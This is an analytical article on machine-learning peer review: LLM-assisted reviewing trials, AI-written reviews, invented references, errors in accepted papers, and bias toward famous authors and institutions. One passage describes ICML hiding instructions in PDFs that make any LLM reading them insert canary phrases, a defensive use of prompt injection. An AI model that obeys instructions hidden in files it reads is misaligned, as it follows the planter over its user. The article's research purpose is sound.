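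### Giving reviewers feedback

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at ICLR 2025 in which an LLM system checked reviews. The researchers randomly divided 11,553 papers into three groups, with none, half or all of the reviews eligible for feedback. An hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system sent them private suggestions about vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Reviewers could ignore the suggestions.

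Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their review, compared with 9.4% in the control group. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of LLMs. The system pointed out that the paper already had results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3.

In a blind comparison, two AI researchers preferred the revised review to the original in 89 of 100 cases. But Thakkar and colleagues drew those cases from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the 89% doesn't represent all the reviews in the trial. Revised reviews were also about 80 words longer, and in an earlier NeurIPS experiment cited by Kim and colleagues, evaluators rated reviews more highly after useless text was added to them.

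ICLR accepted 32.3% of the papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewers' scores did not change noticeably either. The feedback probably made some reviews clearer. The trial is poor evidence on whether reviewers caught more errors, because the feedback system rarely commented on misunderstandings and did so only when it could quote the relevant passage.

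### Two rules on LLMs at ICML 2026

By 2026 many reviewers were using LLMs, and ICML tested whether two rules on their use made any difference. One rule banned LLMs entirely. The other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, or draft the review.

For 29.4% of ordinary research papers, the authors insisted on the ban. That left 16,877 papers whose authors would accept either rule, and the organisers moved a random tenth of them, 1,686 papers, to the ban. Kim and colleagues report that ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers it moved and 26.5% of the rest. The average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a scale from 1 to 6. Given the sample sizes, the ban could have lowered a paper's chance of acceptance by up to about 2 percentage points or raised it by up to about 3.

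The organisers also assigned 1,920 reviewers at random to one rule or the other. In the 940 papers with a reviewer under each rule, the average scores differed by 0.002. Reviews under the permissive rule were 5.5% to 7% longer, and in the first comparison area chairs rated them very slightly better.

Many reviewers didn't follow the rules, so these results don't show that LLMs have no effect on reviews. In a survey of 1,486 reviewers and area chairs after the conference, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban said they had used an LLM anyway. Of those under the permissive rule, 36.5% admitted at least one forbidden use. Common explanations were workload and uncertainty about what was allowed. The survey was anonymous, but it reached only about 7% of reviewers, over-represented those who had won awards for their reviewing, and excluded those the conference had caught.

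An AI-text detector, software that estimates how much of a text an LLM wrote, suggests a smaller gap between the two groups than the survey does. Among the randomly assigned reviewers, it classed 48% of reviews under the ban as written by a human, against 35% under the permissive rule, though it may well flag reviews that an LLM only polished. If the rule changed the behavior of only 13 reviewers in 100, the trial had little chance of detecting an effect of LLM use. Even if help from an LLM raised a reviewer's score by half a point, which would be a lot on a six-point scale, the average difference between the groups would be about 0.065, and the uncertainty in the paired comparison was about 0.07 in either direction. The trial does show that choosing one rule over the other made almost no difference to authors.

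ICML also gave reviewers under the ban PDFs with hidden instructions for any LLM reading the file to include two particular phrases in its output, chosen at random from a list of about 170,000. A review containing both phrases was very strong evidence that the reviewer had uploaded the paper to an LLM. The organisers checked every match by hand and caught 398 people who were reviewing as a condition of submitting their own work. They rejected 497 of those people's submissions, about 2% of the conference's total, regardless of the papers' quality.

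The trap flagged around 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban, far below the 22.5% of reviewers who admitted to using an LLM. It could catch only reviewers who uploaded the PDF and left the phrases in their reviews.

### How many reviews LLMs write

The largest count of AI-generated reviews comes from ICLR 2026, which allowed reviewers to write with LLMs. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) uses labels from the company Pangram, whose detector classed 15,899 of 75,800 reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated. For ICLR 2024, *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) estimated that LLMs had assisted with at least 15.8% of reviews. The 2024 figure is a minimum, but it covers any LLM assistance, while the 2026 figure counts only fully generated reviews, so LLM use has very probably grown.

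Russo and colleagues also found that when an AI-assisted review and a human review of the same paper had different scores, the AI-assisted score was higher in 53.4% of cases. Papers near the acceptance threshold were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted if they had an AI-assisted review than comparable papers without one. This seems to conflict with the ICML trial, but reviewers in 2024 were not randomly assigned to use LLMs. Those who chose to use them may have been more lenient, or less confident and so less willing to reject papers. The ICML trial avoids that problem, but it compares two groups that both used LLMs a good deal.

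AI-written reviews may also predict acceptance less well than human ones. Baumann and colleagues compared the two on 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had at least one review of each kind. In pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, the average human scores ranked the accepted paper higher 82% of the time, and the average AI scores did so 71% of the time. Part of the gap arises because most papers had more human reviews than AI ones, and an average of three scores is steadier than a single score. Agreement with the final decision also does not prove that a review was right, particularly when area chairs could see the human scores.

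What LLMs focus on in peer review matters for outsiders. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions*, found that since LLMs arrived, reviews at leading AI conferences have devoted more space to summary and surface clarity and less to originality and replicability. A paper's wording alone can also sway LLM reviewers.

### What authors expect

Complaints about reviewing come mostly from rejected authors, and authors have a poor sense of their chances. Just after the NeurIPS 2021 deadline, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues asked all submitting authors how likely each of their papers was to be accepted (*How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, 2022). The question mentioned that NeurIPS had recently accepted about 21% of submissions, but the median answer was 70%. The conference accepted 25.8%.

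Authors who gave their paper a chance of 35% or less were about right. Above that, the predictions had no relation to the outcome, so a paper given 90% did no better than one given 40%. Authors provided only about a quarter of the possible predictions, and some may have exaggerated in case their reviewers saw the number, despite assurances that they wouldn't. These problems seem unlikely to account for a nearly threefold overestimate.

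Most authors would therefore be unpleasantly surprised even by perfect reviewers. Rastogi and colleagues quote a half-joking 2009 essay by Anderson, which observed that a narrowly rejected author who overrates the paper will think it better than much of the programme, "implying (to the author) that the program committee was incompetent or venal". The number of complaints therefore can't show how often reviewers are wrong. An author's conviction doesn't help identify which complaints are justified, though some are, since another committee would have accepted around one in six rejected papers.

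Authors aren't reliable judges of their own papers either. When an author had one paper accepted and another rejected, the decisions contradicted the author's own ranking of the two 34% of the time. But co-authors who ranked the same pair of joint papers contradicted each other almost as often, in 32% of cases. If the people who know the work best can't agree on which paper is better, some of the disagreement between committees may be impossible to remove. In over 30% of responses about rejected papers, authors said they thought more highly of the paper after reading the reviews.

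Authors whom NeurIPS had invited to review or serve as area chairs predicted their papers' chances of acceptance better than authors it had not invited. The uninvited authors were mostly new to the field or junior in it, and outsiders would be in this group. An outsider's surprise at a rejection is therefore weaker evidence of unfair treatment than an experienced reviewer's.

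## Errors in reviewed papers and in preprints

Committees often disagree, and reviewers can miss planted errors. Acceptance could still be a useful sign if accepted papers contained fewer mistakes than preprints. Several teams have audited papers to test whether they do. Most started with the references, because software can look up whether a cited paper exists, while checking a proof takes an expert.

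### Invented references

LLMs sometimes make up references, with plausible titles and the names of real researchers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked up the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some genuine references can't be traced, so they treated the rate of untraceable references just before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 as ordinary error and counted only the excess. They estimate that papers from 2025 contain 146,932 invented references.

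Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) treats all four collections searched as preprint servers. One of them, PubMed Central, is an archive of journal articles and accounts for nearly two thirds of the August 2025 total.

| Collection | Contents | Invented references per 1,000 | Estimated number, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | preprints in physics, mathematics and computing | 3.9 | 3,353 |
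| bioRxiv | preprints in biology | 2.1 | 478 |
| SSRN | preprints in social science, law and humanities | 19.1 | 767 |
| PubMed Central | journal articles in medicine and biology | 2.7 | 8,140 |

The fairest comparison here is between bioRxiv and PubMed Central, since both cover the life sciences, and the rate is slightly lower in bioRxiv's preprints. arXiv's rate is higher than either, but computer science, where LLM use is heavy, pushes it up.

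These figures can be converted only roughly into rates per paper. arXiv received 284,486 new papers in 2025, according to *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open language models. That is about 23,700 a month, so August's total is roughly one invented reference for every seven papers. A similar calculation for PubMed Central, using its average monthly output since 2020, gives about the same rate. The share of papers affected must be lower, because some contain several invented references. SSRN's figure can't be converted, because reference lists were available for only 57% of its papers.

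All of these numbers depend heavily on the method. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares them with a *Lancet* study that also searched PubMed Central and found 4,046 fabricated references in total, about half of what Zhao and colleagues estimate for a single month. The *Lancet* team checked references that had a standard identifier and counted individual fabrications, whereas Zhao and colleagues estimated a statistical excess. Given a gap that large, rates from different studies are weak evidence of whether preprints or reviewed papers have fewer fabricated references.

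The conference audits have the same problem. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-text detectors, scanned papers from two conferences. *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions* (Esau, Shmatko and colleagues) covers papers still under review, and *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues) covers accepted ones. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) covers accepted papers at four conferences, including NeurIPS. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) covers eight AI and security conferences. Its software flagged 2,530 references, which 16 people spent about a month checking, and more than two thirds of the flags were false alarms.

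| Papers | What counts as affected | Share affected |
|---|---|---|
| 300 ICLR 2026 submissions (Esau and colleagues) | at least one invented reference | 16.7% |
| 4,841 accepted NeurIPS 2025 papers (Shmatko and colleagues) | at least one invented reference | 1.1% |
| Accepted NeurIPS 2025 papers (Russinovich and colleagues) | at least two, including real works with largely wrong author lists | about 5% |
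| Accepted papers at eight conferences, 2025 (Xu and colleagues) | at least one reference with an untraceable title | 1.6% |

GPTZero's two figures are weak evidence that review removes more than nine in ten of the affected papers, because they come from different conferences and the 300 ICLR submissions may not be typical. The NeurIPS figure is also probably too low. If one accepted paper in twenty has two or more invented references, the NeurIPS 2025 papers contain over 500 invented references, and GPTZero listed 100.

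Only four of the 50 ICLR submissions with invented references had an average review score of 6 or more out of 10, so the conference would probably have rejected most of the others even if no reviewer had looked at a reference list. If the 300 submissions were typical and ICLR accepted 27% of them, including those four, about 5% of the accepted papers would have had an invented reference, compared with 17% of the submissions.

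In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 23 of 30 reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected a fake one. NeurIPS told its 2025 reviewers to flag invented references. Reviewers for the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which covers language technology, spotted many, but ACL found over 100 more papers with invented references among those it had already accepted and rejected them just before publication. Software checks references better than reviewers do, at a cost that Russinovich and colleagues put at about four cents a paper.

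ICLR also checked its 2026 submissions with software, had at least three people look at each flagged paper, and rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference. It did not publish a count of these rejections, but desk rejections for all reasons came to 779, or 4% of submissions. If one submission in six had an invented reference, there would have been about 3,250. Some authors probably withdrew their papers before they could be rejected, but the rest of the gap suggests that GPTZero's 300 submissions were worse than average or that ICLR applied a stricter definition.

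arXiv's moderators do not audit references either, and arXiv has since announced one-year bans for authors who post invented ones. The papers that moderators turned away had a rate of 2.2% by August 2025, about five times that of the papers they let through. This is the same kind of filtering as at ICLR, but weaker, since Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of invented references still reached the site.

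People disagree about how much an invented reference matters. Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, quotes the NeurIPS board's reply that the content of the affected papers is not necessarily invalid. The board's example was an author who gives an LLM a partial description of a real paper and asks for a formatted reference. For one paper on GPTZero's list, the authors replied that the reference was a garbled version of a real one, which they supplied. *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, objects that authors who don't check an LLM's output either don't understand its errors or don't put accuracy first, and that machine-learning researchers have little excuse for not understanding them. Both points seem right, because an invented reference is decent evidence that authors were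 careless but very weak evidence that their theorem is false.

### Mistakes in the mathematics and the results

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 read 2,500 randomly chosen papers that NeurIPS, ICLR or TMLR had accepted, and list only errors with a clear right answer, such as wrong formulas, invalid proof steps and miscalculated tables. A second pass removed false alarms. The system found an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of papers. More than half of the mistakes were mathematical.

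The researchers checked 316 of the system's findings by hand and confirmed 263, or 83%. They also planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, and the system caught 60% of them. If both rates hold generally, the true average is about 4.66 × 0.83 / 0.6, or between six and seven mistakes per paper. This estimate is rough because planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, and the 316 findings all came from papers in which the system had reported something serious.

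Most of the mistakes are minor. The system labelled a mistake "potentially substantive" if it could change a result, alter its interpretation or confuse a typical reader, and it found at least one of these in 24% of ICLR papers, 31% of NeurIPS papers and 36% of TMLR papers. One ICLR 2021 paper claims that its method always gives different graphs different representations, but a step in the proof doesn't follow. Another paper overstates the size of a dataset by a factor of 100. TMLR had the highest rate, although its reviewers are supposed to concentrate on whether the evidence supports the claims. Its papers can be longer, which leaves more room for mistakes, and Bianchi and colleagues controlled for length only at NeurIPS.

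The number of mistakes per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Part of the rise could be due to NeurIPS requiring appendices in the same file, but the number also rose when the system read only the first ten pages.

Even very selective journals such as the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most prestigious in its field, let small errors through. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), mathematicians translated the main statements of 50 of the journal's papers into a form that a computer can check, then used LLMs to look for discrepancies. In seven papers the theorem as printed was false because an assumption was missing. Most of the missing assumptions were trivial, and a specialist would probably supply them without noticing.

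These audits show that accepted papers contain many mistakes. They covered no rejected or unreviewed papers, so they don't show whether preprints contain more. ICLR publishes its rejected submissions, so the same system could compare them with the accepted ones.

Attempts to reproduce results also leave a gap in the comparison between reviewed papers and preprints. Edward Raff spent years reimplementing the methods of 255 machine-learning papers and succeeded with 162. *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (Raff, 2021), a later analysis, dropped venue type as a factor because its reduced data included only one workshop paper.

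### The selection problem

Accepted papers could look more reliable than preprints even if conferences accepted papers at random, because authors have some idea which of their papers are weak and may not submit them. Suppose 20 of 100 preprints have a serious error, and authors submit 50 of the 100, of which only 5 have an error. If the conference accepts 20 of these 50 at random, on average 2 will have an error. The error rate is then 10% among accepted papers and 22.5% among the other 80 preprints.

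Zhao and colleagues compared arXiv papers containing invented references with papers from the same field and month. In the papers with invented references, the last authors, often the senior members of their teams, had published 62% fewer papers before 2023. Small teams also had higher rates of invented references. Inexperienced authors are probably less likely to submit to a leading conference, and less likely to get in if they do, so their mistakes remain disproportionately in papers that haven't passed peer review.

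An opposite bias makes the gap look smaller than it is. Most accepted papers are also on arXiv, so comparing a conference with the whole of arXiv partly compares the accepted papers with themselves.

Following the same papers from preprint to publication avoids much of this. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with untraceable references to their published versions in journals, and estimated that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Reviewers, copy editors and authors had together removed about one in seven. The estimate doesn't measure how many affected papers the journals rejected. Of the 9,245 preprints with an untraceable reference, only 3,992 had been published elsewhere by December 2025, though others may have been under review. The estimate is also for biology, but machine learning conferences allow less revision than journals do, so they probably don't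 remove a much larger share.

*Comparing Published Scientific Journal Articles to Their Pre-Print Versions* (2018) used five measures of similarity to compare the titles, abstracts and main text of arXiv preprints with the published articles, and found very little difference. This held even for the first version uploaded, so the similarity can't be explained by authors copying reviewers' corrections into the preprint. But these measures barely change when a sign in an equation is corrected or a condition is added to a theorem, and such corrections may be the most valuable thing a reviewer contributes. The study shows that reviewers seldom get papers rewritten, but they may still often get errors fixed.

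### How each route corrects errors

By 2018, authors had posted more than one version of about 35% of arXiv papers. They can also withdraw a paper, though the earlier versions stay online. Correcting a preprint is quick, but it relies on authors admitting a mistake. These corrections are public, and *K2-Horizon* describes a test of mathematical error-finding built from mistakes that authors had corrected in later arXiv versions.

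Journals have permanent editors who can decide to publish corrections, editorial notes and retraction notices. Conferences are better at handling errors before publication than after it. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* requires authors who find a significant error before the final version comes out to tell the programme chairs promptly and either correct or retract the paper. After publication, the chairs' job is over, and the next year's chairs have thousands of new submissions to deal with.

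Readers who find an error in a paper can write a blog post or comment on PubPeer, a website for criticism of published papers. Neither earns much professional credit. Some researchers have therefore proposed that conferences open a track for refutations, in which critics could publish reviewed papers showing that earlier ones are wrong. Critics can already submit a refutation to the ordinary track, but it competes there with papers on new methods, and the reviewers look for novelty.

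A correction also has to reach the people who repeat the error. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title for the paper on AugMix, a well-known method, in 16 papers at three conferences, and suspect that it came from OpenReview's citation button. Invented references spread in a similar way. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that don't seem to exist. These entries are there only because other papers cite the works, so an author who looks one up may conclude that it is real.

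## Does it matter who the authors are?

The NeurIPS experiments could not detect a bias that both committees shared, such as a preference for well-known authors. Researchers test for this preference by showing the authors' names to some reviewers and hiding them from others. In single-blind review, reviewers know who wrote the paper, but authors don't know who reviewed it. In double-blind review, which the large machine-learning conferences use, neither side learns the other's names. The trials give good evidence that reviewers favour famous authors, but weaker evidence on how much this harms unknown authors.

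### Trials that showed or hid the names

*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes the main trial in computer science, held at the 2017 Conference on Web Search and Data Mining (WSDM). Reviewers were randomly split into two groups of 121, and only one group could see the authors' names and affiliations. Two reviewers from each group reviewed each paper. The trial stopped before the reviewers discussed the papers, so that it would not put any author at a disadvantage.

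Tomkins and colleagues used the double-blind reviewers' scores to measure the quality of each of the 500 papers, then tested whether the authors' identities helped to predict the scores from reviewers who saw the names. Having a famous author, meaning one with at least three earlier WSDM papers and 100 publications, multiplied the odds of a positive score by 1.63. Having an author from one of the top 50 universities multiplied them by 1.58, and having one from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook multiplied them by 2.10. In their model, an average paper with none of these advantages had about a 14% chance of a positive score from a reviewer who saw the names, and the same paper from one of those companies had about a 25% chance.

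These multipliers may overstate the bias, because the scores of two blinded reviewers are a poor measure of quality. Their scores for the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38. If famous authors really do write better papers, the blinded scores will miss part of the difference and the model will count it as an effect of the name. A reviewer who ignored the names could then appear to favour famous authors. A cleaner test would have compared how strongly blinded and unblinded reviewers favoured famous authors. Tomkins and colleagues note that the bias could also be understated, because all reviewers read anonymous PDFs, which may have weakened the effect of the names.

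Reviewers who saw the authors' names also volunteered for about a fifth fewer papers (19.9 on average, against 24.9), and their choices leaned towards papers from top universities and companies.

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) changed only the name on a finance paper that two of the team, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, had written together. Smith, who won the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2002, had about 54,000 citations, and Inoua, an early-career researcher, had 42. Both worked at Chapman University, so their affiliation can't explain any difference. A journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper, which had not been posted online. The cleanest comparison covers 313 reviewers who accepted an invitation without names and then received one of three versions of the paper.

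| Name on the paper | Reviews | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua (novice) | 101 | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Smith (laureate) | 102 | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name also rated the paper's information as newer, its conclusions as better supported, and its figures and tables as more appropriate.

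Reviewers whose invitation named Inoua, the novice, were milder than those who had accepted an anonymous invitation before seeing his name, and the difference from fully anonymous review was no longer statistically significant. Smith's advantage remained. The study used only one paper, and its two authors were very far apart in fame, so the gap between a typical professor and a typical newcomer is presumably much smaller. Inoua also had a university post, so he was not an outsider.

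Gains for famous authors are easier to detect than losses for everyone else because the losses are spread over more papers. At WSDM, 81 of the 500 papers had a famous author. If seeing the names raised those papers' acceptance rate by five percentage points and the number of places stayed the same, the rate for the other 419 papers would fall by only about one point. That drop would be too small to detect in a trial of that size, even though the other papers would lose as many places in total as the famous authors' papers gained.

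Other trials have had mixed results. Tomkins and colleagues summarise a trial by Rebecca Blank in which the *American Economic Review* randomly assigned 1,498 papers to single-blind or double-blind review in the late 1980s. Authors from the top and bottom institutions did about equally well under both. Authors from mid-ranked institutions, from abroad and from outside academia did better when reviewers saw their names. The non-academics probably included many economists at central banks and government agencies, whose affiliations would have helped them, so the result may not apply to people with no affiliation. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* describes a study of how reviewers judge abstracts, and its title states the finding.

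A well-known study by Peters and Ceci seems to show a much larger effect. They resubmitted twelve published papers to the same journals under invented names from invented, obscure institutions, with no control group resubmitted under the original names. Editors or reviewers recognised three, and the journals rejected eight of the other nine, often citing serious flaws in method. The NeurIPS experiments suggest that new reviewers would have rejected many of these papers even under the original names.

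### Conferences that changed their rules

ICLR switched from single-blind to double-blind review in 2018. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy, 2021) uses the conference's public records to compare the years before and after, dividing each year's papers into thirds by their authors' average citations. From 2017 to 2018, scores fell for the third with the most-cited authors and did not change detectably for the other two. Acceptance rates did not change significantly for any group, probably because many of the affected papers were well above the acceptance threshold. From 2018 to 2019, both double-blind years, scores stayed about the same for all three groups.

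This is fairly weak evidence, because a regression on the same data, which assumed that scores rise steadily with prestige, found no effect of the switch. A comparison of two years also can't separate the effect of the new rule from changes in the papers that authors submitted. As *Uncovering Latent Biases in Text* (2020) points out, ICLR still allowed preprints with names on them after the switch, so reviewers could probably still identify some authors. But many authors waited until after the decision to post their papers. Sun and colleagues found that 12% of papers went online after the decision in 2017, and 55% in 2018.

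*Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compares 71 computer science conferences, using 21,535 articles. Researchers who had not published at a conference before had a smaller share of its papers if it used single-blind review. According to *Double-Anonymous Review for Robotics* (2024), which summarises the study, newcomers were about twice as common under double-blind review. The difference was largest for experienced researchers who were new to that conference, and there was none for people new to the whole field. Double-blind review may help an outsider who already publishes elsewhere in computer science more than someone writing a first paper. But the study counted published papers, not submissions, so newcomers may have submitted more often to double-blind conferences.

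Some evidence comes from policies that let authors choose whether to submit anonymously. *Association between author metadata and acceptance* (2022) cites a study of a policy that encouraged but did not require anonymous submissions. Acceptance rose by 5.6% for low-prestige authors and fell slightly for high-prestige ones. The paper also cites an analysis of 128,454 articles in Nature-branded journals, in which authors from less prestigious institutions were more likely to choose double-blind review.

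### How a preprint undoes anonymity

A conference can remove the names from a PDF, but a reviewer who searches for the title online may find the same paper on arXiv with the names attached. In anonymous surveys for *To ArXiv or not to ArXiv* (2022), Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues asked reviewers at ICML 2021 and the 2021 ACM Conference on Economics and Computation (EC) whether they had deliberately searched for any of their assigned papers. At ICML 36% said yes, and at EC 42% did.

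Only 16% of ICML's reviewers answered, so the figure of 36% for those who searched for a paper they were reviewing is uncertain. If none of the others had searched, the true rate would be just under 6%. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that it is higher than 36%, because reviewers who broke anonymity may have been reluctant to reply. The question also covered all of a reviewer's papers together, so the chance that a reviewer looked up any particular paper is lower.

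Some reviewers don't need to search for a paper because they have already seen it. In 8.4% of responses about ICML papers that were already on arXiv, reviewers said that they had seen the paper outside reviewing. The figure was 10.9% for papers with an author from one of the ten highest-ranked institutions and 7.2% for the rest. If each paper had four reviewers who came across papers independently, about 37% of the preprints from the top ten institutions would have had at least one reviewer who had already seen them, compared with 26% of the others.

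Reviewers can also guess who wrote a paper. Rastogi and colleagues cite a study in which reviewers at three double-blind conferences were invited to name the authors. Between 14% and 30% of reviews included a guess, and most guesses got at least one author right. That implies that between a tenth and a quarter of reviews correctly named at least one author.

Conferences have mostly stopped trying to keep preprints from revealing authors to reviewers. The Association for Computational Linguistics used to ban authors from posting or discussing their papers online from a month before the deadline until the end of review, but dropped the ban in January 2024. The survey data suggest the ban did little to hide authors, since reviewers were almost as familiar with ICML preprints from the last month before the deadline as with older ones (8.1% against 8.6%).

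NeurIPS allows preprints and told its 2026 reviewers that coming across a submission's preprint is not a conflict of interest. Authors may not label the public version as under review at NeurIPS, and the organisers may treat aggressive advertising of a submission as a violation. A few venues were stricter in 2022. The networking conference INFOCOM, for example, did not allow preprints before acceptance.

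### Does early posting change the decision?

Jung and colleagues found that ICLR accepted papers on arXiv at a higher rate than other papers between 2017 and 2025. This doesn't show that posting helps, because authors may prefer to post their better work.

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried to control for paper quality. They took 1,486 ICLR submissions from 2018 to 2022 that had been posted before the review deadline and matched each with a similar submission that had not. The 18 matching features included topic, length, and the authors' citations and institutions. Early posting was associated with an acceptance rate roughly 10 percentage points higher. But the early papers also later received about twice as many citations as their matches, so they were probably better papers.

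They then used citations to correct for this. If $A$ is the acceptance rate of a group of papers and $C$ the share of them that became highly cited, the estimated effect of posting early is

$$(A_{\text{early}} - A_{\text{other}}) - (C_{\text{early}} - C_{\text{other}})$$

The second bracket is the difference in quality. Across nine definitions of "highly cited", the effect was below 4 points in seven and statistically insignificant in four. The effect did not differ significantly between groups of authors. Before the correction, the estimates were lower for the ten highest-ranked institutions (2.4 points) than for those ranked below 100 (12.2 points), although the margins of error overlapped.

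The correction works only if posting early does not itself attract citations and if quality raises acceptance and citations by the same number of points. Neither condition is likely to hold exactly. If an early preprint gets more readers and therefore more citations, the correction subtracts too much and understates the effect. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't check the assumption about citations, and recommend a randomised trial.

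Other studies test whether the benefit depends on whose name the preprint reveals. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) found that at ICLR 2020, being visible on arXiv helped papers from Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Cornell as much as adding 0.67 points to their average score would have. The benefit was close to zero for the rest of the top ten and institutions outside it. This is limited evidence that well-known institutions benefit more, because it comes from three universities at one conference and others in the top ten saw almost no benefit.

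*Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) is a stronger study. It examines the 10,416 ICLR papers from 2019 to 2025 whose scores were closest to the acceptance threshold, where the area chair has the most discretion. At equal scores, the acceptance rate was 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower for papers without an author from a top-25 institution. The gap was 3.4 points for papers whose authors could be identified from an arXiv preprint before the decision, and 0.2 points for the rest. It arose in the area chairs' decisions, not in the reviewers' scores.

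Area chairs may have been responding to real differences in quality that the scores missed. If they had held less prestigious authors to a higher standard, those authors' accepted papers should have done better afterwards than other accepted papers, and their rejected papers better than other rejected papers. Ibrahim and colleagues ran 27 tests of this, using citations, novelty and where rejected papers eventually appeared, and none supported a higher standard. But these tests would not detect an area chair who used a famous university as an accurate hint of quality. Double-blind review is supposed to prevent area chairs from using such hints, even when they are accurate.

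The results of Elazar and colleagues are compatible with those of Ibrahim and colleagues. Borderline papers were about 38% of those that Ibrahim and colleagues could analyse, so a gap of 3.4 points among them amounts to about 1.3 points across all submissions. A study with 1,486 pairs can measure a difference in acceptance only to within about 3 points either way, and less precisely for subgroups. *Association between author metadata and acceptance* examined 5,313 borderline ICLR papers and found only weak evidence that information about the authors was linked to area chairs' decisions.

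Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Open Review?*, studied reviewers' scores at ICLR 2026. They ranked institutions in ten tiers and compared papers posted on arXiv before reviewing began with papers that stayed off it until after the decisions. Scores rose with institutional prestige in both groups, but rose faster for the papers posted early, whose authors' names reviewers could have found. The extra rise from the bottom tier to the top was between 0.06 and 0.19 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and was statistically significant in two of the three ways they measured a paper's prestige. Between 70% and 86% of the advantage of prestigious institutions was there even without a preprint, so names revealed by preprints can explain only a small part of it.

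### What LLM reviewers do with a name

An LLM can review the same paper many times under different names, which makes it easy to isolate their effect. *Justice in Judgment* (Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) gave nine models 252 papers from ICLR 2025 and changed only the affiliation, using eight highly ranked universities and eight lower-ranked ones. The rating stayed the same in 65% to 97% of comparisons, depending on the model and on whether ICLR had accepted the paper. When it differed, all nine models gave the highly ranked university the higher rating more often. The models also tended to favour a senior researcher over an undergraduate, and an author with 100 leading publications over one with none. One model's review called a paper's Carnegie Mellon affiliation "a good sign", and another flagged the University of Lagos for "potential resource constraints".

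Whether an author's affiliation affects decisions depends partly on how unstable the ratings are. With Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite as the reviewer, adding a lower-ranked university to a paper with no affiliation turned 17% of acceptances into rejections, but adding a highly ranked one also turned 10% into rejections. So the university's rank accounts for about 7 points, and the rest looks like noise from changing the prompt.

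Newer models have the same bias. Zhao and colleagues asked five of them to rate 600 ICLR 2026 submissions, describing the author as either little known or a senior figure with over 100,000 citations. Four of the models gave ratings 0.2 to 0.6 points higher when the author was described as senior. This gap is larger than the one the researchers found among human reviewers at ICLR, but the prompt stated the author's reputation, whereas a human reviewer had to find the preprint and recognise the name. In double-blind review, an LLM would not normally see the name either, unless it searched the web and found the preprint.

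### Authors with no institution

Nobody appears to have published an acceptance rate for authors without an institution, the figure that would matter most to outsiders. The studies of prestige either leave these authors out or combine them with others. Zhao and colleagues could not place about 10% of authorships in any tier, and this remainder mixes hospitals, government agencies and national laboratories with unidentified affiliations. Tomkins and colleagues counted unaffiliated authors as non-academic, along with company staff. Ibrahim and colleagues compared the top 25 institutions with everyone else, so independent researchers are grouped with professors at the university ranked 26th.

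ICLR could probably calculate something close to the missing figure. For 2027 it limits people who have never published at a major conference to one submission each, so it has to identify them. Their acceptance rate would show newcomers their odds, but it would not show whether a low rate came from weaker papers, unfamiliar style or prejudice. Comparing the rates for newcomers whose names were on arXiv and those whose names were not would help to isolate the effect of the name.

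The nearest available evidence is Huber's experiment, in which showing reviewers the name of an unknown author, Inoua, raised the share recommending rejection from 48% to 65%. A preprint would usually do less harm, because only some reviewers find it. If a third of them found it and reacted as strongly as Huber's reviewers, the share recommending rejection would rise by about 6 percentage points.

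### Posting or waiting

An outsider who submits to a double-blind conference without posting a preprint keeps reviewers from seeing an unknown name, but also delays the paper's public release, possibly for years if it is rejected repeatedly. A preprint lets people find the work without a committee's approval.

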